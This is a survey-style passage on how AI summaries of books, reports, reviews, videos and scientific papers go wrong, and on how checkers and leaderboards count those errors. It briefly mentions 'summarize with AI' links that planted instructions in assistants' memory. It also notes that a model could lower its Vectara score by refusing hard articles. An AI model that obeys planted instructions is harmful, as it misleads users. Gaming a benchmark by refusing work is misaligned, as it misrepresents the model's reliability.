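Researchers still summarize books in chunks. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) used both procedures with GPT-4o-mini and a small Llama model. *NexusSum* (Kim and Kim, 2025) introduced a longer procedure for novels and scripts. A model rewrites dialogue as prose, summarizes the chunks, joins the summaries and compresses the result in several rounds. On one set of film scripts, this procedure scored 65.73 on BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning to a reference summary, compared with 54.81 for a single request. Kim and Kim believe that turning dialogue into prose improves coherence, but the score is weak evidence of that, because Goyal and colleagues found that BERTScore fails to penalize coherence errors.

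Splitting a book into chunks is now often unnecessary. The two models in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, have context windows of a million tokens, enough for books of close to 600,000 tokens. A model that reads a whole book at once doesn't have to reconcile separate chunk summaries or repeatedly shorten a running summary. This has probably made coherence errors rarer, but the recent evidence is indirect.

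The evidence most favorable to the models comes from *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, in which Liu and colleagues had people score summaries from 1 to 5 on several qualities. Averaged over five collections, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher on coherence than the human-written references. The human summaries scored higher on informativeness, which is close to coverage. One of the collections was long Chinese web novels, but the average doesn't show how coherent the models' summaries of novels were.

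These scores may also reflect how smooth the sentences are, as the ratings in *SNAC* did. Liu and colleagues found that the models used a narrower vocabulary and simpler sentence structures than the human writers, which they think raised the models' coherence scores. By another measure, neighboring sentences were closer in meaning in the human summaries, which suggests that people moved from point to point more gradually. But the raters had passed a qualification test that most applicants failed, and their coherence scores agreed well (an alpha of at least 0.72 on every collection). Their scores are therefore more trustworthy than the crowd ratings in *SNAC*, though raters who agree may still all be rewarding smooth sentences.

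Scrambled order no longer seems to be a serious problem. Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Flows*, asked nine models to summarize 150 novels and used another model to match each sentence of a summary to the chapters it described. They then measured how closely the sentences followed the order of the chapters. With 1 as a perfect match, Wikipedia's plot summaries scored 0.70, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.73 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.62. The models' averages include requests that gave only the title and author. When the models had the full text, only two small ones were consistently less orderly than Wikipedia. Liu and colleagues likewise found that models kept closer to the order of the source than people did. A summary in perfect order can still be hard to follow, as the one about Mr. Hale's logbook is.

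Missing links between events are a more stubborn problem, and they can appear even when the source is short. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja, 2025) describes a fairy tale in which a dragon is in the middle of a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him, and he chases the prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the waking, so the dragon was asleep and then chasing the prince. Both statements are faithful to the tale, but together they make no sense. Sclar and colleagues call this a continuity error, a statement that must be false given the rest of the story and what readers know about the world. Reading the whole source doesn't prevent such errors, because they arise when the model chooses what to leave out.

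It is hard to know how often this happens. Sclar and colleagues had several models write summaries of about 1,000 words for 200 fairy tales, and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for continuity errors. It flagged 31% of the original tales and 45% of the summaries by GPT-4o, the lowest rate of any model tested. Many of these flags are probably false alarms, given how many of the originals were flagged. In a separate test on stories of under 1,200 words, half of them with a planted error, Claude was right 74% of the time, about as often as undergraduate English majors. It did much worse on longer stories, and the original tales were presumably longer than their summaries, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. The summaries were also written by models from 2024, and newer ones may leave out fewer of these links.

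## Omissions, emphasis and unmet requests

A faithful, readable summary can still be useless to the person who asked for it. Suppose an inspector reports on a small road bridge. The deck and railings are in good condition, and the six bolts she checked, out of 40, have light rust. One support has a crack, and trucks should stay off the bridge until someone repairs it. A town clerk asks a language model for a two-sentence summary to send to local delivery companies. The result could fail the clerk in at least four ways:

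| Failure | Possible summary | What is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A central point is missing | The deck and railings are in good condition. Six bolts have light rust. | The crack and the warning about trucks are gone |
| The emphasis or tone has shifted | The bridge has a sound deck, good railings and only light rust on the six bolts the inspector checked. Trucks should wait for a repair to one support. | A danger sounds like routine maintenance |
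| A finding is too broad | The bolts have light rust. Trucks should stay off until someone repairs a cracked support. | Nobody checked the other 34 bolts |
| The summary ignores the request | A page on every part of the bridge, in engineers' terms | The clerk wanted two sentences for delivery companies |

Strictly speaking, the claim about the bolts is also unsupported, and a careful judge of faithfulness would reject it. It belongs in this section because the error comes from omitting a qualifier, "six of 40". The error is easy to miss because the summary and the report both mention rusty bolts.

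### Why there is no single correct summary

If a report on a bridge covers a crack, the railings and the bolts, different readers need different summaries of it. Delivery companies need to know about the crack. Someone who walks across the bridge every day may care more about the railings, and an engineer planning next year's maintenance may want the bolts first. Labelers using OpenAI's coverage scale judge whether a summary contains the "important" information, so they have to decide what is important and to whom.

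*Remembered as Brief* (2026), a paper on what AI assistants leave out of their answers, describes one way to define importance more precisely. Earlier researchers counted a fact as critical if removing it changed the decision a model made after reading the text. By this test, the fact that a bridge is cracked is critical for a truck driver, who would otherwise cross, but probably not for a pedestrian. So the test only works once someone has specified the decision.

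Some failures are clear without any stated request. Almost no one would want a summary of a traffic accident that doesn't mention the accident. Whether the length or intended audience is wrong depends on what somebody wanted. A 400-word summary, for example, is too long only if somebody wanted a shorter one. Emphasis falls between these cases, and researchers disagree most about how to judge it.

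### Leaving out the main event

Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno report an extreme case of omission in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (September 2026). They made two 25-second clips in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. In both, a red car turns right at an intersection and hits a pedestrian, who falls and gets up. One clip has a stop sign at the corner and the other has a yield sign.

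According to TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge*, ChatGPT and Gemini each summarized each of the two clips five times, for a total of 20 summaries. The researchers had listed 19 central details, and the summaries omitted 51.6% of them on average, according to the paper as quoted in The National. Nineteen of the 20 summaries didn't mention the collision.

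Lack of space can't explain the omissions. According to Centrum.cz's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů*, the prompt asked for everything relevant in at least 300 words. The summaries averaged about 305 words, or 12 for each second of video. ChatGPT and Gemini omitted central details at almost the same rate (52.1% and 51.1%).

The models may not have detected the collision. Some summaries stated that there was no pedestrian, which suggests that the models missed the event rather than chose to omit it. Models often process video as a sample of still frames, and a brief impact can fall between them. A model that summarizes a written accident report can read the word "collision", so the 51.6% figure is weak evidence about summaries of text. The figure also comes from only two models and two nearly identical clips. Five summaries of one clip by one model are likely to repeat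 the same mistake, so the 20 summaries provide less evidence than 20 independent ones would.

Readers can't easily notice omissions like this. TecnoAndroid describes a police report that AI wrote from body-camera footage, in which an officer turned into a frog because the microphone had picked up *The Princess and the Frog*. Anyone would catch that mistake. But a fluent account of a red car turning right at an intersection looks complete to a reader who doesn't know that the car hit someone.

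The researchers also tested how a faulty summary affects people's memory of events they have seen. Participants watched a video, and 24 to 48 hours later they read a 21-sentence summary by ChatGPT, one sentence per page. Some of the summaries named the wrong road sign. Everyone then said which sign they remembered from the video. The analysis covered 328 people, according to Techno-Science's *ChatGPT can alter your memories*. Of those who read an accurate summary, 83.6% named the correct sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one.

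Telling people that an AI had written the summary didn't significantly help. Among those who read the misleading version, 46.3% answered correctly when they thought the writer was an AI, compared with 43.4% when they thought it was a human professional.

TecnoAndroid overstates the result when it concludes that more than half of the participants came away with a false memory. About 55% of the *misled* group answered incorrectly, and some of them had probably forgotten the sign, since 16.4% of people got it wrong even after an accurate summary. The accurate summary also reminded people of the right answer, so the gap between the groups reflects both that help and the harm from the misleading summary. The experiment shows that people who check a summary against their memory may not catch its errors. Because it planted a false detail rather than removing a true one, it doesn't show that leaving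 out the collision would make people forget it.

### Changes of tone

Product reviews are useful for studying changes of tone because they usually give a verdict that a summary should preserve. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had six models summarize 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o-mini labeled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers counted the sentiment as changed if the labels differed.

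News coverage of this University of California San Diego study has been imprecise about what several of its figures measure. The university's announcement, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, reports that sentiment changed in 26.5% of reviews. The paper's figure is 26.42%, averaged over reviews and interviews together. Across the six models, the rates average 22.4% for reviews and 30.5% for interviews.

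The announcement also reports that people are 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary than after reading the original review. This comes from an experiment in which 70 people said whether they would buy a product, without spending any money. They said they would in 84% of cases after reading a summary and in 52% after reading the original, a difference of 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 60%.

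More importantly, the summaries in the experiment were not typical. Alessa and colleagues told their peer reviewers that they used summaries that wrongly turned neutral or negative reviews positive. The first version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), reports that such changes to positive made up only 3.7% to 4.0% of the review summaries from each of four models. The most common change for all four was from positive to neutral, which would presumably make people less keen to buy.

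The experiment shows that people respond strongly to a summary that reverses a lukewarm or bad review, but not that AI summaries increase sales overall. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries of reviews, cites consumer research showing that negative reviews can influence purchases more than positive ones, so losing criticism may still do more harm than losing praise.

The rates of changed sentiment are also uncertain. In a test on 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the reviewers' star ratings 92% of the time. The lowest rate of changed sentiment for any model on reviews was 14.5%, and labeling errors could account for a fair part of that. Many reviews also mix praise and complaints, so a small change in wording can move one from "positive" to "neutral" without misleading anyone. In their reply to the peer reviewers, Alessa and colleagues say they chose the longest reviews,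 which averaged about 2,200 tokens. Short reviews may leave less room for a summary to go wrong.

One peer reviewer argued that a change of emphasis can be reasonable editorial judgment, and that without human-written summaries, nobody knows whether models do this more than people do. Alessa and colleagues answered that they had picked material where such judgment should mostly not apply, because a summary of a product review should keep the writer's verdict and all parts of an interview are equally valid. The academic overseeing the peer review accepted this for product reviews but not for interviews, since there would be no point in summarizing an interview if every part mattered equally. That seems right, because a summary of a long interview has to favor some answers, and if the important ones are gloomy, the summary should be gloomier than the interview. The interview figures are therefore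 much weaker evidence of failure than the product review figures.

### The beginning and the middle

A model can also shift emphasis by relying more on some parts of the source than on others. Alessa and colleagues divided each source into thirds and measured how close in meaning the summary was to each third. They flagged a summary if its similarity to the beginning exceeded its similarity to the middle by more than 0.05, on a scale where 1 is identical meaning. On average they flagged 10.12% of summaries, but the rate varied widely between models. On reviews, the rate was 5.4% for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, and 23.7% for Google's larger Gemma 3. The researchers agreed with a reviewer that they had no strong reason for choosing the 0.05 threshold.

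Favoring the beginning of a source is sometimes reasonable, because news articles usually put the most important facts first and a reviewer may start with a verdict and then explain it. It is more clearly a problem when the source is several documents in no particular order, since a document shouldn't count for less just because it comes later.

Language models make less use of information in the middle of their input than near either end, a pattern researchers call "lost in the middle". *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (2024) tests whether this affects accuracy as well as coverage. The hypothesis was that a model that pays little attention to the middle should make more errors when it does write about it. In the tests, summaries were less faithful to the documents in the middle. A long summary may therefore leave out much of the middle of the source and misstate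 what it does include from there.

This is hard to measure because the automatic checkers that score faithfulness have to read the same long source. If a checker also overlooks the middle, it may miss the passage that supports a claim and mark a correct claim as unsupported. The paper therefore examines how position affects the measures.

One remedy that Alessa and colleagues tried is to summarize each third of the source separately and give each about a third of the final length. This guarantees the middle some space, but it gives just as much to a third that contains nothing important, so it replaces one arbitrary emphasis with another. It wouldn't help much with a bridge report in which the crack takes up one line.

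### Findings stated too broadly

Scientific results usually come with limits on who took part, how many of them benefited and what the researchers measured. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether models keep those limits. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of them summaries of abstracts and 600 of full articles, and looked for three kinds of broad conclusion:

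- A generic claim describes a whole category without saying how many. "Parental warmth is protective" is an example, if the study only found this in some of its participants.
- A present-tense claim extends a result beyond the sample. "The treatment reduced pain" describes what happened to the participants, while "the treatment reduces pain" suggests that it works in general.
- An action-guiding claim turns a finding into advice. A study may find that patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder benefit from a therapy without recommending that doctors prescribe it.

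Broad conclusions are not always wrong, and scientists draw them too. Of the 200 original abstracts, 54% contained at least one. Peters and Chin-Yee used the originals as the standard and counted how many more of the summaries contained one, without judging whether the evidence justified it.

They tried three prompts. The first just asked for a summary, the second told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the third told it to avoid inaccuracies. On 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which contained a broad conclusion, these are the numbers of summaries that had one:

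| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |

Across the whole experiment, asking for accuracy made overgeneralization more likely, nearly doubling the odds of a broad conclusion compared with the simple prompt. One possible reason, though only a guess, is that a model asked for accuracy drops exact figures because they are easy to get wrong. Without its figure, "62% of patients improved" becomes "patients improved", which is broader and less faithful to the source.

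The newer models from OpenAI and Meta did worse than the older ones. Depending on the prompt, the increase over the originals was 45 to 60 percentage points for ChatGPT-4o and 69 to 73 for LLaMA 3.3 70B. Summaries from Anthropic's Claude models, old and new, did not differ significantly from the abstracts. Making models more capable therefore doesn't inevitably cause the problem, though the comparison can't show what Anthropic did differently.

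Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of 100 clinical articles with those that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a service for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, while the models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" than the experts' to contain broad generalizations. This figure (4.85) is a ratio of odds, which is larger than the ratio of rates when the outcome is common. For example, broad generalizations appeared in 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries and 20 of the abstracts, which is 3.25 times the rate but over seven times the odds. The comparison with experts included only OpenAI models and DeepSeek, and adding Claude would probably have narrowed the gap.

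The most frequent change was from a claim about a stated number or share to a generic one, which loses information whatever the tense. A doctor who reads that a drug helps patients can't tell whether it helped most of them or a few. The present-tense criterion is open to objection, because a model may write "the drug reduces pain" simply because summaries are often in the present tense, and many readers will take it as a report of one study.

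Lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, helped more than the accuracy prompt. At a temperature of zero, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Developers can change this setting, but people using a chatbot's website usually can't. The most recent models in the study date from early 2025, so the rates may no longer hold. The same test still works on newer models because it requires only the original text and a careful reader.

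### Length, audience and purpose

Models seem to meet requests that can be checked by counting more easily than requests that call for judgment. In the accident study, the summaries were supposed to run at least 300 words and include everything relevant. They averaged just over 300 words and left out the collision. Peters and Chin-Yee's request for accuracy also went unmet. Alessa and colleagues tried 18 ways to fix the problems they had measured, including telling models not to omit any part of the text or alter its sentiment. According to UC San Diego, some worked for particular models and situations, but none worked everywhere, and some made the models less reliable in other ways.

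A request to write for a particular audience is harder to satisfy, because a summary for a beginner should change the wording without removing facts the beginner needs. *Remembered as Brief* cites studies in which assistants gave less complete answers when the user appeared to be a layperson, a non-native speaker or someone with low health literacy. Those studies concern answers to questions, but the same could easily happen in a summary. A patient who asks for a discharge letter in plain language still needs to know which drugs not to combine.

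*Remembered as Brief* mainly discusses preferences that an assistant has stored from an earlier conversation, such as a liking for short answers. The assistant may later apply such a preference to an unrelated question where brevity is dangerous. The user may not have expressed the preference at all, because the assistant can infer it or content from elsewhere can plant it. The paper cites cases of "summarize with AI" links that carried instructions for the assistant's memory. Someone who clicks such a link could receive summaries shaped by a request they never made.

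A request for brevity justifies leaving things out, so the paper measures both what is missing and whether the assistant tells the user about it. This seems a sensible standard for summaries too. A sentence such as "The report also contains a safety warning" fits almost any length limit and lets the reader decide whether to look.

A model can't disclose an omission it didn't detect, as may have happened with the collision. Disclosure also takes up words, and a labeler comparing two short summaries may prefer the one that uses those words for content. A labeler who doesn't know who the summary is for has to imagine a reader, and the model learns to write for the kind of reader its labelers tended to imagine.

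## How errors are counted and how common they are now

Google's AI Overviews are short answers that a language model writes from web pages and that appear above the ordinary search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, compared about 7,500 of them with the pages they cite. By their count, 11.0% of the claims lacked support in those pages, and 58.1% of the overviews contained at least one such claim.

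The two figures describe the same errors, and a headline could use either. An error rate means little unless readers know whether it counts claims, sentences or whole summaries. The rate also depends on how hard the sources were to summarize and on who or what decided that a claim was unsupported.

### Claims and whole summaries

Suppose each claim in a summary has a 2% chance of being unsupported, and errors are independent. The chance that all claims in a ten-claim summary are supported is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so about 18% of such summaries contain at least one error. In general, if the error rate per claim is *p* and a summary has *n* claims, the share of summaries with an error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the same 2% rate, about 45% of summaries with 30 claims contain an error.

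Errors tend to cluster in real summaries, because a source that leads to one error is likely to lead to another. For overviews with about 13 claims each, 11.0% of them unsupported, the formula predicts that about 22% of overviews would have no errors. The actual share was nearly twice that, because the errors were concentrated in fewer overviews than they would have been if they were independent. The formula is therefore useful for seeing how much the unit of counting matters, but not for converting one study's rate into another's.

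The error rate also depends on how the text is split into claims. "Police arrested two men in Leeds in April" could be one claim or several, since it gives a number, a place and a month. If only the month is wrong, the error rate is 100% when the sentence counts as one claim and perhaps 25% when it is split up. Xu and colleagues had a language model split the overviews into claims. Two people checked its work on 100 overviews and found that very few of the claims it listed were faulty, but that it had missed at least one fact in 62 of the overviews.

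The choice of sources can change an error rate even more. In *FaithBench*, human annotators found unwanted hallucinations in 396 of 750 summaries, or 53%. Bao and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, so this figure is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use.

### Word overlap

For many years, researchers mostly scored summaries with ROUGE, a family of measures from 2004 that count how many words or short phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighboring words. Suppose the reference is "Police arrested two men after the robbery", and two systems produce the summaries below. The ROUGE-1 score is the share of the reference's seven words that also appear in the summary, and the ROUGE-2 score is the share of its six word pairs that do.

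| Summary | Faithful? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Police arrested three men after the robbery | No | 6 of 7 (0.86) | 4 of 6 (0.67) |
| Officers detained a pair of suspects following the hold-up | Yes | 1 of 7 (0.14) | 0 of 6 (0) |

The false summary scores much higher because it differs from the reference by only one word. ROUGE treats "two" like any other word and doesn't use the source. It can even reward hallucination, since XSum's references contain details that the source doesn't support, and a model that guesses them correctly scores higher.

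ROUGE is easy to compute and can show whether a summary covers roughly the right topics, which was more useful when many systems failed to do so. It was never suited to finding one wrong number in an otherwise good summary, which is now a more common problem than missing the topic.

### Checking a summary against its source

An entailment classifier estimates whether one text follows from another. A simple checker splits the source and the summary into sentences and uses the classifier to score how well each source sentence supports each summary sentence. It keeps the best score for each summary sentence, then averages these scores. "Police arrested three men" would score poorly against every sentence of an article about two arrests.

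Comparing a summary sentence with one article sentence at a time fails when the support is spread across several. If an article reports two arrests on Monday and a third on Tuesday, no single sentence supports "Police arrested three men this week", although the article as a whole does. Later checkers reduce this problem by comparing claims with longer passages. People have labeled few hallucinations by hand for training these checkers, so one of them, MiniCheck, uses training examples created by GPT-4.

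Another method turns the summary into questions. A program turns "Police arrested three men" into "How many men did police arrest?", and a second model answers it from the source. If the answer is "two", the claim is counted as an error. The method shows which detail is wrong, but it can only find errors in details the questions cover. It also has to recognize when two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

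The newer approach is to give a large language model the source and the summary and ask whether the source supports everything in the summary. Depending on the prompt, the model checks a list of claims or judges the summary as a whole. It needs no special training and can combine evidence from several parts of the source. But it can make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the summary, and it may favor its own writing.

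FACTS Grounding, a leaderboard for answers based on supplied documents, combines the verdicts of models from three companies to limit judges' favoritism toward their own answers. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested for this favoritism by having three models judge each other and themselves. (RAG is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents that a search has found.) Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked itself second, while the other two judges ranked it first. This result is reassuring, but it comes from one small comparison.

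Researchers still test the other methods against human annotations, though these are slow and expensive to collect. Annotators also disagree, especially about harmless additions. Tamber and colleagues found some clear mistakes among FaithBench's human labels, so even a perfect checker would not match every label.

### How well checkers agree with people

Tamber and colleagues scored many checkers against human labels using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unfaithful summaries a checker flags and the share of faithful ones it passes. Guessing scores 50% no matter how common the errors are. For FaithBench, they left out summaries that annotators had labeled questionable or benign, so the checkers only had to tell unwanted hallucinations from faithful summaries.

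The table gives balanced accuracy for checkers that read the whole summary at once. The AggreFact summaries come from systems that predate ChatGPT, and the RAGTruth ones come from models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2.

| Checker | AggreFact | RAGTruth summaries | FaithBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlignScore-large | 72.7% | 52.8% | 50.3% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 52.6% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 79.9% | 79.4% | 55.7% |
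| GPT-4o as judge | 81.6% | 82.6% | 65.9% |
| o3-mini-high as judge | 82.1% | 79.8% | 68.8% |

The first three are smaller models trained for the task, and the last two are general-purpose models given a prompt from FACTS Grounding. On FaithBench, the trained checkers did little better than guessing. One of them, HHEM-2.1-Open, improved to 66.7% when given one claim at a time, but its score on AggreFact fell slightly.

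The checkers probably perform better on everyday summaries than they did on FaithBench. The selection put HHEM and GPT-4o at a particular disadvantage, because Bao and colleagues used those two, among others, to find articles on which checkers disagreed. Still, the RAGTruth results suggest that a checker that scores well on older systems' summaries will not necessarily score well on newer ones. AlignScore-large did well on the older summaries but hardly better than chance on the newer ones.

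FaithJudge, which Tamber and colleagues built to improve on these results, gives a language model examples from the same source. Each FaithBench article has ten summaries from different models, with human labels. To judge one of them, FaithJudge works as follows:

1. It puts the article and the other nine summaries into the prompt.
2. It includes the annotators' notes on those nine, which mark the exact words at fault, the relevant part of the article, and the kind of hallucination.
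3. It asks the judge for a verdict on the tenth summary.

With o3-mini-high as the judge, the annotated examples raised balanced accuracy from 68.8% to 84.0%, mostly by helping the judge catch more hallucinations. The examples probably help because different models often get the same passage wrong, so a note on an error in one summary makes it easier to find errors in others. The notes also show how strict the annotators were, which may explain some of the judge's improved agreement with them.

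FaithJudge's ranking of models was also closer to the human one. Tamber and colleagues ranked the ten models by how many of their summaries contained any kind of hallucination. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, FaithJudge ordered six differently from the human ranking, while an existing leaderboard that used HHEM ordered 16 differently, or about a third.

FaithJudge needs human labels for other summaries of the same source, so a developer can use it to test new models on a fixed set of articles but not to check a summary of a new document. New models may also make errors that none of the labeled examples contain.

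A checker with 84% accuracy can also give a poor estimate of how common errors are. On FaithBench, FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations (81%) and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 faithful ones (13%). Suppose a checker with these rates examined 1,000 summaries, of which 50 were unfaithful. It would flag about 41 of the 50 and about 126 of the 950 faithful ones, giving an error rate of 17% when the true rate was 5%. False alarms should be rarer on easier summaries, but when errors are uncommon, even a few false alarms can distort the estimate.

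### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells AI tools to businesses, has run a public leaderboard of hallucination in summaries since 2023. Each language model summarizes the same articles, and Vectara's own checker, HHEM, scores every summary from 0 to 1. A model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that score below 0.5, so a summary with a single wrong date counts as much as one that is mostly invented.

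The original test had about 1,000 short articles, with a median length of 217 words. A quarter had about 42 words or fewer. As models improved, the top scores became very close, and Vectara replaced the test in late 2025. The new one has over 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, in fields including law, medicine and finance. About half are complex texts, such as a reference manual explaining how a chip's pin settings determine its boot order.

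Rates on the new test were much higher. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, at 3.3%, while Gemini 3 Pro, then just released, had 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Vectara attributes the rise to the new articles. Its data supports this, since rates were higher for complex articles than for simple ones and tended to rise with length. The number of articles matters less, because a larger sample makes a rate more precise but does not raise it.

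Other changes probably contributed too. The new prompt allows a summary up to 20% as long as the article, which is 40 words for a 200-word article but could be thousands for the longest. Longer summaries contain more claims. If 1% of claims were wrong and errors were independent, about 5% of summaries with five claims would contain an error, compared with 18% of those with 20. A model could therefore score worse on long articles without becoming less reliable per claim.

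The prompt also tells the model not to infer anything. Working out that a story involved three fugitives would break this rule, though most definitions of faithfulness allow such inferences.

The checker seems to have changed as well. Tamber and colleagues report that the older leaderboard used HHEM-2.1-Open, which anyone can download, while the new one uses Vectara's commercial version. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection Commercial vs Open Source: A Deep Dive* compares the open version with HHEM-2.3, a commercial one, on RAGTruth summaries known to contain hallucinations. At every source length, the commercial checker caught at least 75.8% of them and the open one caught at most 37.7%. Leaving false alarms aside, switching from the open checker to the commercial one would at least double the reported hallucination rate for the same summaries.

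Comparing one model's score on the old leaderboard with another's on the new one doesn't show that models are getting worse. Part of the rise in measured errors with article length may also come from the checker overlooking support in longer texts.

Vectara has a commercial interest in the results, because high rates make its products look more necessary. It sells HHEM and a tool for correcting hallucinations, and its announcement of the new leaderboard ends by offering both. The articles are private, which keeps developers from training models on them but also keeps outsiders from checking the verdicts. To its credit, the company has published evidence against its own checker in the FaithJudge paper, which was written mostly by its employees. The leaderboard is a reasonable guide to large differences between models on one fixed test, but a less reliable estimate of how often a summary of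 someone's own document will be wrong.

A model can keep its hallucination rate low by saying very little. It could also improve its rate by refusing to summarize difficult articles, because the leaderboard excludes refusals. Vectara therefore publishes the share of articles each model summarized, and its list of the 25 best models includes only those that summarized at least 95%.

### Whether reasoning models do worse

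Several of the models with rates above 10% on Vectara's new test are reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. This has encouraged the view that reasoning makes summaries less faithful. It could, because a model that reasons about an article may draw conclusions the article does not state and then include them in the summary.

Other tests do not show the same pattern. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates for 12 models on summaries, answers to questions and short business descriptions. Two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro (6.65%) and DeepSeek's R1-0528 (9.78%), did better than the non-reasoning models GPT-4o (15.85%) and Llama 3.3 70B (16.44%). Another reasoning model, o3-mini-high (12.52%), did slightly worse than GPT-4.1 (11.94%). These rates are not comparable with Vectara's, because the FaithJudge test includes other tasks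 and favors sources that had already led some model to hallucinate.

The University of Hong Kong's *Beware AI's Tall Tales* tested 37 models in Chinese and ranked GPT-5's reasoning mode first for controlling hallucination. The ranking covers both false claims about the world and output that departs from its context, so some of GPT-5's advantage may not come from being more faithful to a source.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in size, developer and training, and some may write longer summaries. A fair test would run one model with reasoning switched on and off, hold the length of its summaries constant, and have people check the results. For now, Vectara's results show that reasoning does not guarantee faithful summaries, but they don't establish that it causes hallucinations.

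### Search, news and medicine

Xu and colleagues' study of AI Overviews provides some of the best recent evidence from a product in wide use. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they entered 55,393 trending US searches into Google, and 7,583 of them produced an overview. The researchers collected the pages that each overview cited and had Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, a model from xAI, check 98,020 claims against them:

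| Result | Share of claims | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear or approximate support | 89.0% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the source describes a loop around it, without entering orbit) |
| The cited pages conflict | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film (one page gives 2023) |

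The last three rows add up to the 11.0%, or about one claim in nine. The conflicting pages may not belong in that total, because an overview that agrees with one of its two sources has not invented anything, though it could have mentioned the disagreement. Without them, the rate is 9.6%.

That rate is probably still too high. The researchers could not collect posts from Facebook, YouTube and similar sites, so claims that came from them would look unsupported. Xu and colleagues calculate that if every doubtful claim in an overview citing such a site were supported there, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather searches were also a problem, because Google takes temperatures and forecasts from live data, and the numbers had often changed by the time the researchers saved the cited page. Mostly for this reason, only 48% of claims in the climate category passed.

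Two people checked 100 of the Grok model's verdicts, 20 for each of its five labels, and agreed with 98, including all 60 verdicts of "not mentioned", "contradicted" or "conflicting". The agreement is strong, but 20 verdicts per label are too few to rule out an error rate of several percent. The annotators also worked from the references that the model had matched to each claim, so they might have missed support elsewhere.

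Health overviews had the highest share of supported claims, at 94.8%, but the sample included only 74 of them. A claim supported by its cited page can still be wrong if the page is wrong. The study also cannot show how often an overview left out a warning that a patient needed.

Human judges have found higher rates of problems in answers about news. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, for which journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attribution, appeared in 31%, and major accuracy problems in 20%.

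The 45% figure covers much more than hallucination, though it is sometimes taken as a hallucination rate. The assistants had to find their own sources, and an answer could fail for correctly reporting an outdated article. The 20% figure is closer to the subject here, though it also includes outdated information. Both figures are percentages of whole answers, so neither can be compared directly with Xu and colleagues' 11.0% of claims. Their 58.1% of overviews is the closer comparison, but it counts small errors that a journalist might not have considered significant.

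Error rates in medicine look much lower, partly because errors are counted per sentence. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (2025), Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences from consultation notes written by language models, and found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences. If errors were independent, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one. The true share is probably lower because errors cluster, but a doctor who signs several such notes a day would still encounter errors regularly.

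## How preference training works

A preference pair records which of two summaries somebody chose. To learn from it, developers have to turn many such choices into changes in the probabilities that a model gives to words. OpenAI's 2020 project did this in a loop:

1. Sample summaries of a post from the current summarizer and other sources.
2. Ask labelers which of two summaries is better.
3. Train a reward model, which gives a summary a score, to predict their choices.
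4. Train the summarizer to write summaries that get high scores.
5. Return to the first step with the new summarizer.

### Collecting comparisons

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the loop began with a model that had been trained by supervised fine-tuning on Reddit posts and their TL;DRs. The researchers kept only reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, so that length would have less effect on which summary looked better. They then paired summaries from several sources, including the fine-tuned model, later versions of the summarizer and the references.

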